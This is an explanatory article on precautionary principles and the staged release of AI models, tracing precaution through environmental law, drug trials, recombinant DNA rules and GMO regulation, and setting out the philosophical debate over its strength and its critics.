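# Precautionary principles and the staged release of advanced AI systems

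## What precaution and staged release mean

A precautionary principle is a rule that permits or requires protective action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved the harm will occur. Governments began to write such rules into environmental law in the 1970s. In a staged release, a product's maker gives it to a few people or releases a limited version, watches what happens, and extends access if the results are acceptable. The phrase "staged release" became familiar in artificial intelligence in 2019, and many AI developers now use some kind of staged release for their models.

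Precaution and staged release belong together because staging is a middle course between banning an uncertain technology and releasing it outright. It limits the damage a mistake can do and produces evidence for the next decision.

### Known odds, unknown odds and lasting harm

Decision theorists speak of risk when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk in this sense, because decades of claims give a fair idea of how many houses will burn, though not which ones. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a third case, ignorance, in which even the list of outcomes is incomplete.

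A new AI model usually presents a mixture of these. Its developer may foresee that scammers could use it to write fraudulent emails, but have no data to estimate how many will. Users may also find dangerous uses that nobody anticipated. Precautionary principles are mainly meant for such cases, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis works best when the odds are known.

People who write safety standards use the word "risk" more broadly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI hazards and remedies, defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. That definition leaves open whether anyone can estimate the probability, so a company that reports a "low risk" may have measured a low probability or may only have found no reason to suspect a high one.

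Harms also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A polluted pond may recover once the factory stops discharging waste, but a species that lived only in that pond will not come back. In most real cases, repair is possible but slow or expensive. Reversibility matters to precaution because it determines how far people can rely on learning from their mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that proof of the link between asbestos and lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage.

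Reversing a decision may not undo the harm it has already led to. A company can switch off its chatbot to prevent further harm, but this does not return the money that a user has already lost to fraud.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

A precautionary rule must specify which harm it guards against, how much evidence of that harm triggers it, what action follows, and who must prove what. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the first three a "tripod" and treats them all as adjustable. One version he gives bans an activity if irreversible harm is merely possible. Another requires a substitute, if a feasible one exists, when there is some scientific evidence of such harm.

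Under the principle of proportionality, a more plausible and more severe threat justifies a stricter precaution. Besides banning a product, a regulator can ask for warnings, restrict who may buy it, require monitoring, or set a waiting period.

In many areas of regulation, an objector has to show that a product is harmful before the authorities will restrict it. Some precautionary rules reverse this burden of proof and require the seller to show that the product is safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the seller has to prove safety only up to some threshold, which is open to debate, and critics are mistaken when they take the reversal to require absolute certainty, which nobody could provide. The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety. A seller who must demonstrate safety has a reason to run tests, while one whose product is legally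 presumed safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to investigate.

Writers on the subject commonly distinguish two strengths of precaution:

- Weak precaution: uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for inaction.
- Strong precaution: the activity must wait until its proponent shows that it is safe enough.

The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992, is the usual example of the weak form. Under this form, a government may allow a product to be sold while it funds research and requires warning labels, whereas the strong form keeps the product off the market during the research. Usage varies, however, and the critics whom Steel answers call any rule "strong" if it requires precaution against every plausible and serious hazard, whether or not the proponent carries the burden of proof.

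Under a general formula by the economist Alan Randall, society should apply a remedy more potent than some level R if the evidence for a threat is stronger than some level E and the threat is more serious than some level T. Randall wants remedies to protect people and also to generate evidence about the threat and about how well the remedies work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that the more likely a remedy is to produce such evidence, the lower E and T may be. Releasing a product in small, closely watched steps protects people less than a ban but yields more information about how they use it, so on Randall's reasoning a fairly modest suspicion of a threat can justify staged release.

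### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. A language model, for example, takes in a piece of text, called a prompt, and produces more text in response. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and large models have billions of these. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help. They can also change its behaviour by training it further on data they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

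Most people use a model through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The weights stay with the developer, who can record requests, limit their number and close accounts. The product therefore usually includes more than the model. Gipiškis and colleagues call the whole arrangement a system and give the example of ChatGPT, which combines a model with a filter for harmful content.

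That filter is a safeguard, which is any measure that makes harmful use or harmful behaviour less likely. Other safeguards include training models to refuse certain requests and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets round these measures. For example, if a model refuses to give instructions for making a poison, a user might ask for the same instructions as dialogue in a novel. In red-teaming, testers attempt such attacks and report the weaknesses they find so that the developer can fix them. A single exercise may take several experts hundreds of hours, according to Gipiškis and colleagues. Red-teaming can also reveal only the weaknesses that testers thought to look for, which is one reason to keep monitoring a model after release.

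How long a safeguard lasts depends on how users access the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can improve a filter overnight for every user. But Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that people who have downloaded a model can remove the filter. The developer has little way of knowing when this happens.

### Ways of staging a release

A developer can stage a release by model size. It trains several versions of one design, publishes the smallest and weakest, and holds the larger ones back while it studies how people use the small one. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The method assumes that studying a small model helps developers anticipate what the larger versions will do.

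Staging by users changes who has access to a model while the model stays the same. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which examines how much AI developers disclose about their models, found seven developers that describe the stages of their releases. Google describes starting with internal testing, then giving access to trusted testers outside the company, and then to a small portion of its users. People under 18 get access later, after additional testing. Developers normally choose the groups themselves, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulating bodies administer tiers based on the user's purpose (learning, exploration or frontier work).

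A developer can also stage a release by function. Everyone gets access to the model, but some functions come later or only to vetted customers. For example, a developer may at first offer only question answering through an API and add fine-tuning later. It may also hold back web browsing or code execution, or allow some uses and forbid others.

Developers can stage a release by form of access, changing how people reach the model. Solaiman describes a gradient from a fully closed system, through use on the developer's website or through an API, to downloadable weights and finally full openness, where the training data and other components are also public. An engineer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing research papers and the general design first, then an API or a trial page, and the weights last. Releasing the weights differs in kind from the earlier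 steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that once a developer publishes weights, the risks spread irreversibly and across borders, and users can remove the safeguards with relative ease.

The remaining variable is scale of use. The model, its functions and the kind of customer stay the same while the number of people or requests grows. Software engineers call this a canary release. A new version first handles a small share of the traffic, and the share rises if nothing goes wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends the practice for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The developer sets automatic criteria for accepting the new version and automatic triggers for withdrawing it, such as an alert that private data has leaked or an unusual pattern in the agent's use of its tools.

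Developers often combine these methods. Google describes phasing releases by country and language as well as by type of user, so a single expansion may change both the size and the makeup of the audience. If problems appear, it is harder to tell which change caused them.

### The four parts of a staged release

Every staged release needs limited exposure, observation, a release condition and a way to retreat. The release condition is the evidence required before the system moves to the next stage.

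Suppose a company has built a model that reads hospital records and proposes doses of medicine. The model could cause an overdose. In tests on old records, it occasionally proposed ten times the correct dose. That is enough evidence for concern, though nobody knows how often this would happen on a working ward. The company accepts the burden of showing that the model is safe enough and draws up the following plan.

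| Stage | Users | What the company observes | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 pharmacists in two hospitals, who check every dose | All proposals, with the pharmacists' corrections | At least 5,000 proposals and no more than one dangerous error per 1,000 |
| 2 | Pharmacists in 40 hospitals | All corrections, and a random sample of the proposals that pharmacists accepted | The same error limit, met separately in every age group |
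| 3 | Any hospital that applies | Incident reports and a monthly sample | No further stage; monitoring continues |

The company runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it within an hour. The hospitals keep their old dosing procedure ready, because switching off a tool that a ward depends on could itself endanger patients.

After eight weeks the pharmacists have received 6,000 proposals, four of them dangerous, a rate of one in 1,500, which is within the limit. But three of the four were for infants, who accounted for only 300 proposals, so the rate for infants was one in 100. The company opens the second stage but excludes infants from it. In the third month of that stage, an update makes dangerous proposals more frequent. The company restores the earlier version the same morning, which is called a rollback, and looks for the cause before trying again.

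The plan fails if any one part is removed. If every hospital had received the model at once, many more infants would have been at risk before anyone noticed the pattern. If the company had not kept the patients' ages, it would have seen only the reassuring average. The second stage includes a random sample because corrections reveal only the errors that a pharmacist caught.

The release condition is the easiest part for a developer to leave vague. A company that has already announced a launch date has an incentive to read a doubtful result as a good one, and a written limit makes this harder to do unnoticed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with downloadable weights, recommends that developers tie release decisions to concrete, testable safety criteria. But a numerical limit is not enough on its own. In the example, the company met its condition for the first stage, and only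 a closer look at the errors showed why it should not extend the whole product.

Whether a company can withdraw a model after release depends on how it provided access. If the company had given each hospital a copy of the weights, it could have asked the hospitals to delete the model but could not have ensured that they did. Nobody can decommission a model whose weights are public, which Gipiškis and colleagues list as a separate hazard.

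### How the term changed

In 2019 "staged release" meant publishing successively larger models. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the time between releases let OpenAI analyse risks and apply what it learned from the smaller versions of GPT-2 to the larger ones. Today the term is vaguer and mostly means widening access to one model. Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue has separate entries for offering an API before publishing the weights and for gradually admitting more users. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar measure among its examples of safety mitigations, in which registered users get API access first and access widens after successful monitoring.

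The older practice of releasing successively larger models and the newer one of widening access to a single model produce different kinds of evidence. When OpenAI studied a small GPT-2, it had to infer how a larger one would behave, and that inference fails if a dangerous ability appears only at the larger size. A company that widens access to a single model observes the model itself, but its early users may be more careful or more honest than later ones. Such a company can also restrict access again if it provides the model through an API, whereas OpenAI could not take back a GPT-2 version it had published and could exercise caution only in choosing what to publish next.

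The term also does not specify what starts the next stage. Solaiman describes staged release as taking place over a predetermined amount of time, with intervals for research and for monitoring malicious users. Such a timetable gives people time to prepare, but only a release condition obliges the developer to stop when the research finds a problem.

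## 1970 to 2001: precaution becomes law, and other technologies are released in steps

Precaution first became a legal principle in West Germany, in laws against air pollution. "Precautionary principle" is a later English translation of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means providing for the future, as a household does when it saves for a bad year.

Writers disagree about when the precautionary principle originated. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, trace it to the 1930s, which they call the heyday of democratic socialism. That description is hard to reconcile with Nazi rule in Germany from 1933. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds the principle in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s, and surviving documents fit this later date better. In November 1974 the Bundestag, the federal parliament,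 printed an expert report with a heading on the "consistent application" of the Vorsorgeprinzip (precautionary principle) to air quality.

### From German law to Principle 15

German authorities already had a duty to avert dangers. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), a guide by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), that duty applies when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution applies earlier and aims to keep the danger from arising. For example, the older duty requires officials to act if a factory's dust will probably make its neighbours ill, but only precaution gives them grounds to act when laboratory work merely suggests that the dust might be harmful.

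The Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974 ("immission" means pollution at the place where it arrives) has a two-part purpose clause, which appears in the Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*: to protect against harmful effects and to prevent them from arising. The Act requires operators of plants that need a permit to take precautions. In 1978 the government told the Bundestag that environmental policy went beyond averting threatened dangers and repairing damage, and also required using nature sparingly. Parliament later asked for a plan to cut emissions drastically in stages, and the government answered in 1986 with guidelines on precaution.

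Germany's precautionary principle lowers the standard of proof for state action. The Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, explains that plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough, and that it is then up to the polluter to refute them. The principle lets legislators choose any response from gathering information to banning a substance.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted an early, strict version of the principle in the World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not proceed if nobody fully understands their potential adverse effects. German proposals then brought the principle into talks on the North Sea. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reprints two declarations from those talks. In 1987 ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before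 "absolutely clear scientific evidence" established a causal link. In 1990 they lowered the standard of evidence further by promising to act even where no scientific evidence proved such a link, but they limited this promise to substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is milder than the Charter. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This is the weak form of precaution. It requires no particular measure, and a government may still postpone one because it costs too much for what it achieves. States have to apply precaution only "according to their capabilities", so a poor country is expected to do less than a rich one.

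Negotiators adapted the formula to each treaty. The 1992 climate convention kept the reference to cost-effectiveness, while the biodiversity convention of the same year dropped it and referred to a threat of "significant reduction or loss" of biological diversity. The Maastricht Treaty, also signed in 1992, made precaution a basis of European environmental policy but did not define it, which left judges to work out much of its meaning. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef, which the Commission had imposed to limit the spread of BSE (mad cow disease). The court held that European institutions could protect human health without waiting for the reality and seriousness of a risk to become fully apparent.

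### Wingspread and the wordings compared

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and several partners convened 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had injured them. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed.

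The table compares this statement with German law, Principle 15 and the Commission's guidelines of 2000.

| Text | Which harms | How much evidence | Which action | Whose burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German environmental law | Damage to the environment | Plausible or serious indications | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the concern | The polluter's, once such indications exist |
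| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Not assigned |
| Wingspread | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causal links remain unproven | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives, including no action | The proponent's |
| Commission, 2000 | Effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health that conflict with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, subject to six tests | The producer's for drugs, pesticides and food additives, otherwise case by case |

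All four texts allow action before proof, so they differ less on evidence than their reputations suggest. They differ more on how serious the harm must be and on the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement has no threshold of seriousness and does not mention cost, which exposed it to the charge that precaution, taken literally, forbids everything. It also does not specify how much the proponent of an activity must prove. In its introduction to the statement, SEHN expects those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness", which is far harder than showing that the activity is safe enough.

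Nothing agreed at Wingspread bound any government, whereas the Commission was writing guidance for its own decisions, which it expected other countries to challenge.

### The Commission's six tests

Environmental groups and trading partners wanted opposite things from the European Commission. A week before the Commission published its Communication, the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental organisations, urged it not to let financial concerns limit precaution, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). Exporting countries suspected that European governments would use precaution to keep out foreign goods. The Commission listed avoiding "disguised protectionism" among its aims.

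It answered by separating the decision whether to act from the choice of measure. The decision whether to act is political because it depends on how much risk a society will accept, and doing nothing can be legitimate. Before officials decide, scientists should evaluate the risk as completely as they can. They identify the hazard, describe how severe its effects are and at what dose they occur, estimate who will be exposed, and combine the findings into an overall estimate that includes the uncertainties. Officials should also consider the views of a scientific minority if it is credible and reputable.

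Once officials decide to act, their measure has to pass six tests. Suppose a food colouring has damaged the kidneys of rats at high doses, and nobody knows whether it harms people at ordinary doses.

Proportionality means fitting the measure to the chosen level of protection, without aiming for zero risk. Officials should look for less restrictive measures that protect people equally well. For the colouring, these might include a provisional limit on the dose, a warning to people with kidney disease or a switch to a safer product. The European Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. It also warns against judging proportionality by immediate effects alone. If a substance causes illness twenty years after exposure, officials can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure.

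Under the test of non-discrimination, officials treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise. For example, they could not restrict a colouring in imported sweets while allowing it in domestic ones, but they could set a stricter limit for baby food because infants eat more relative to their body weight.

Consistency means that a measure should be similar in nature and scope to those officials have already taken in equivalent areas where the data are complete. If they only limited the dose of another colouring known to damage kidneys, they would need a good reason to ban this one. Without this test, a government could restrict a product more severely just because less is known about it.

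Officials must also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term. This should include an economic analysis where feasible, but the European Commission adds other considerations, such as whether a measure will work and whether the public will accept it. It follows the European courts in giving public health more weight than economic interests. The environmental groups therefore got part of what they had asked for, since officials must consider economic costs but those costs do not automatically decide whether to act.

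Under the fifth test, review, officials keep the measure as long as the scientific data are incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, and they re-examine it as research advances.

Finally, a measure may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. For example, officials could require the colouring's manufacturer to pay for a study of ordinary doses. The European Commission declined to make this a general rule and wanted officials to consider it case by case.

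### Why a precautionary measure is provisional

The duty to review a precautionary measure exists because officials act on incomplete evidence, and their justification weakens or disappears when better evidence arrives. This reason for review does not apply to a ban on a well-understood poison.

World trade law makes the connection explicit. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, governments must normally base their measures on sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 allows an exception. According to the European Commission, the organisation's appeal judges found four conditions in it, all of which a government must meet:

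- the relevant scientific information is insufficient;
- the government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available;
- it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

The third condition prevents a government from extending a ban indefinitely by declining to investigate. The Commission adds that budget limits and political priorities do not excuse excessive delay.

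A provisional measure can still last a long time. It has no fixed expiry date, and its duration depends on the state of knowledge. Judges decide what counts as a reasonable period from the circumstances, including how hard the information is to obtain, so a restriction may last thirty years if the research takes that long. The Commission's guidelines also do not require officials to state in advance which finding would lead them to lift the restriction. A company may therefore pay for a study, get the result it hoped for, and then learn that officials want another study.

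For drugs, pesticides and food additives, European law goes further and puts the burden of proof on the company before any sale. The European Commission notes that, as an exception, the authorities may allow these products to be used in tests. Medicines need some such exception because animal tests cannot fully show how a drug affects people.

### Drug trials

Drug regulators handle this problem by increasing the number of people exposed to a new drug in phases. The American system took its modern form after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closer control over tests on people.

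In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to between 20 and 80 people, often healthy volunteers. They raise the dose gradually and observe side effects and how the body processes the drug. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and provides the first real evidence of whether the treatment works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients, so that researchers can weigh benefits against risks. Doctors continue to report suspected side effects after the drug goes on sale.

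The company decides whether its results justify another phase, but an ethics board must approve each trial, and the FDA can halt one at any time. Only the FDA can permit the drug's sale. The party with the greatest financial interest therefore proposes each step, and others can refuse it. Some writers later recommended this arrangement for AI.

In 1993, a trial of fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B, showed that phased testing can give false reassurance when the early phases are short. Earlier trials had lasted no more than four weeks. When researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the drug to 15 patients for longer, seven developed liver failure and five of them died. The damage took weeks to appear, and doctors had attributed some earlier symptoms to the patients' existing disease. The small size of the trial kept the number of deaths low.

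Even a phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses. The phases also take years. During the AIDS epidemic, patients who expected to die before the trials ended protested that caution was killing them. The FDA responded by widening access to experimental drugs, and from 1992 it allowed earlier approval based on indirect signs of benefit, with further studies to follow.

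### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Molecular biologists faced a different difficulty in the 1970s, because they did not know whether their work was hazardous. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and to grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments.

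About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to a sealed facility (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, from a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to strains so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, researchers could use a less secure laboratory if they chose a weaker strain.

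Containment started strict and was loosened in steps, based partly on deliberate tests of the feared event. In a P4 laboratory, NIH scientists inserted the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria either failed to infect the mice or did so far less readily than the virus itself. This was better evidence than the absence of accidents, which could have meant either that the hazard was imaginary or that the containment was working. The director of the NIH, advised by a committee made up largely of scientists, began relaxing the guidelines in 1979. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions or were exempt.

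The arrangement delayed some researchers by several years, especially those who studied tumour viruses and had to wait for one of the few P4 laboratories. It also had gaps. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH money, but private companies followed them voluntarily. Local residents had little say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a citizens' panel examined them.

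Laboratory evidence was also of limited help once scientists wanted to work outdoors, because they could infer little about a different bacterium in a potato field from what they had learned about *E. coli* in the gut of a mouse. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria modified to protect potato plants from frost. A federal judge stopped it the following year because the agency had not adequately assessed the environmental effects, and the test did not take place until 1987.

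### Modified organisms in the European Union

The European Union's Directive 2001/18/EC, which replaced a 1990 law, governs the release of genetically modified organisms into the environment. Under its step-by-step principle, developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, taking each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones shows that they can proceed. A modified maize plant would typically move from a greenhouse to small field trials and then to commercial farming.

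Researchers look for different effects at each step. In the greenhouse they see how the plant grows and whether the new gene is stable. In field trials they can observe whether the plant spreads, crosses with wild relatives or harms insects that feed on it. A developer needs written consent from a national authority for a field trial and must report the results afterwards. For commercial release, one country assesses the application, other EU countries may object, and unresolved objections are decided at European level. The developer must monitor the crop while the consent lasts, which is at most ten years, and then apply for renewal.

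Small trials can miss effects that depend on how farmers use a crop. Britain's farm-scale evaluations compared crops modified to survive powerful weedkillers with conventional ones, in split fields at about 60 sites per crop. Results published in 2003 showed that fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds than conventional ones, and so less food for some insects and birds. Modified maize had the opposite effect. These differences came from the spraying that the new gene made possible, so researchers could not have found them by examining the plants in a greenhouse.

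The Directive also leaves much to politics. The Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, complains that the Directive never spells out what precaution requires, so decisions vary with the political situation and the attitudes of the ministries in charge. From late 1998 until 2004, the Union approved no new modified crops, largely because several governments refused to proceed until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. During that time, a company whose crop had passed its field trials could not get to the next step by doing more tests.

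The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a panel ruled that it was unjustified. The panel also rejected bans that individual European governments had imposed on crops the Union had already approved. Those governments had relied on Article 5.7, the exception for provisional measures, but the panel found that it did not apply because there was enough evidence for a proper risk assessment.

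## 1974 to 2015: the theory of precaution and its critics

During the European dispute over genetically modified crops, supporters argued that delay could also do harm, since some of the crops might provide cheaper or more nutritious food. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every choice about a risky technology carries risks, including the choice to restrict it, so a strict precautionary principle forbids every option a government has.

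### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2003) had already set out the argument in detail in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He criticizes a strong version of the principle, which requires governments to regulate whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He adds only a minimal test of scientific plausibility, so that one person's far-fetched worry does not trigger the rule.

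Regulation can itself pose such a risk. People may die waiting for a new medicine to finish its trials, as AIDS patients had protested. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a costly limit on arsenic in drinking water would force local water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

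An expensive regulation may also cause deaths, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. For example, lowering the arsenic limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and save between about five and 110 lives. By one estimate, regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million spent, or about 28 deaths for $200 million. A rule against every possible threat to life would therefore forbid both adopting the stricter limit and keeping the old one. Sunstein does not vouch for the estimate, which other economists dispute. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe it, because a strong precautionary rule accepts speculative evidence.

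He attributes the principle's popularity to psychology. People mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes. They therefore notice what a new product might do to them and overlook what they might suffer without it. Governments are also selective about which risks they guard against. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease.

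The objection does not apply to weak precaution, which Sunstein considers a truism, but a useful one because some people reject it. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. He also finds the European Commission's guidelines generally sensible, but faults them for putting health ahead of economic considerations, since a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense.

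Even against strong precaution, the objection that a precautionary rule contradicts itself holds only if the rule's trigger is so sensitive that the precaution sets it off too. Two options can both carry risks, but one risk may be larger than the other or supported by much better evidence. Governments also do not err equally in both directions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a history of disregarded early warnings among the main motives for precautionary principles.

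### Changing the trigger

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts of the precautionary principle that can vary, which Steel later called a tripod: the harm, the evidence and the remedy. Critics of the principle therefore have to specify which version they object to.

Manson examined an extreme version of the precautionary principle, the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy for any activity that might lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A traditional reply to the wager is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The catastrophe principle faces the same difficulty, because a remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. A ban on a new pesticide might, for instance,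 lead to a failed harvest, a famine and finally a war. Nobody can rule this out completely, so the principle forbids the ban as well.

Manson's analysis confirms the paralysis objection for rules triggered by the mere possibility of harm. He offered no version that avoids the objection and challenged defenders of precaution to produce one with clearly defined terms.

Steel took up this task in his 2015 book, where his account of proportionality has two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

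His main example is climate change. Suppose the rule restricts any activity for which scientists can describe a plausible route to catastrophe. Unlimited carbon emissions meet this condition, but a moderate carbon tax does not, because there is no scientifically plausible mechanism by which it would bring down civilisation. The rule therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

In Sunstein's example, a ban on nuclear power fails the requirement if it would cause a country to burn coal instead, which could plausibly lead to climate catastrophe. The country must then look for another precaution, such as stricter reactor standards or a ban combined with wind and solar power.

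Steel's requirement avoids the paralysis objection because it rules out contradictory recommendations. But every precaution may fail the requirement at a given threshold for evidence and harm. People then have to demand more evidence or consider only worse harms, and consistency alone does not determine how much stricter to be. Sunstein predicted that any amended principle would come to resemble weighing the risks on each side. Steel's version does involve comparing those risks, but officials can use it without first putting a number on each probability.

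### Choosing by the worst case

Another way to avoid paralysis is to apply precaution to fewer situations. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in 2006 using maximin, a rule for choosing when probabilities are unavailable. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B. But if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, many people would choose A, so the rule can be a poor guide for someone who knows the odds.

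John Rawls, whose theory of justice relies on maximin, thought the rule reasonable only in special circumstances. Gardiner adopted Rawls's conditions:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures for them;
- the other options could end in results that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner argued that climate change meets all of these conditions, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, warming might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He also required the threat to be realistic. Other philosophers set similar limits, and Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement".

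This restriction does avoid the paralysis objection. Where the conditions hold, people who take the precaution give up only gains they can do without. The principle does not apply if the precaution could itself cause a disaster.

Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, replied that Gardiner had escaped the earlier objection only by making his principle trivial. People don't need a philosophical principle to decide to avert a possible catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing. In real disputes, the cost matters. A strict climate policy would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty, and in 2024 Sunstein added that eliminating the worst cases for artificial intelligence would mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. Gardiner can answer that the costs need only be small relative to the catastrophe. That makes his principle more useful, but people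 then have to weigh costs against a danger whose probability they do not know.

Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because its examples include known probabilities, which Gardiner's conditions exclude. He thinks a more serious problem for maximin is that regulators almost always know something about the odds. They can often say, for example, that a catastrophe has a probability between 1% and 5%. Even calling a threat unrealistic involves a rough judgement of its probability.

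Philosophers also disagree about what Gardiner's principle captures. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that it matches people's intuitions about precaution and argues that several practices from navigation match them better. The paper rejects the idea of a scale of strength because nobody can rank these practices as stronger or weaker than one another. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) keeps the concern with worst cases but bases it on avoiding risk instead of on a dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, people can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring other outcomes.

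### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein's own proposal drops Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they give up. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he recommends maximin for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, and calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this principle, a precaution must not create catastrophic risks of its own, and its expense limits how far regulators should go. They should also use the least costly means and avoid placing extreme burdens on the people least able to bear them.

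He illustrates the last point with two hypothetical costs of ending the danger of catastrophic warming. If every nation had to contribute $2 million, the cost would surely be acceptable. If the world had to halve its standard of living, he would first want evidence that the probability of catastrophe was not very low. In the meantime, he would take cheaper steps and pay for research.

Sunstein's principle avoids his own objection to strong precaution because it requires regulators to consider the dangers of the remedy too. But it gives less guidance than its name suggests, because he offers no formula for deciding when a cost between $2 million per nation and half the world's income is too high.

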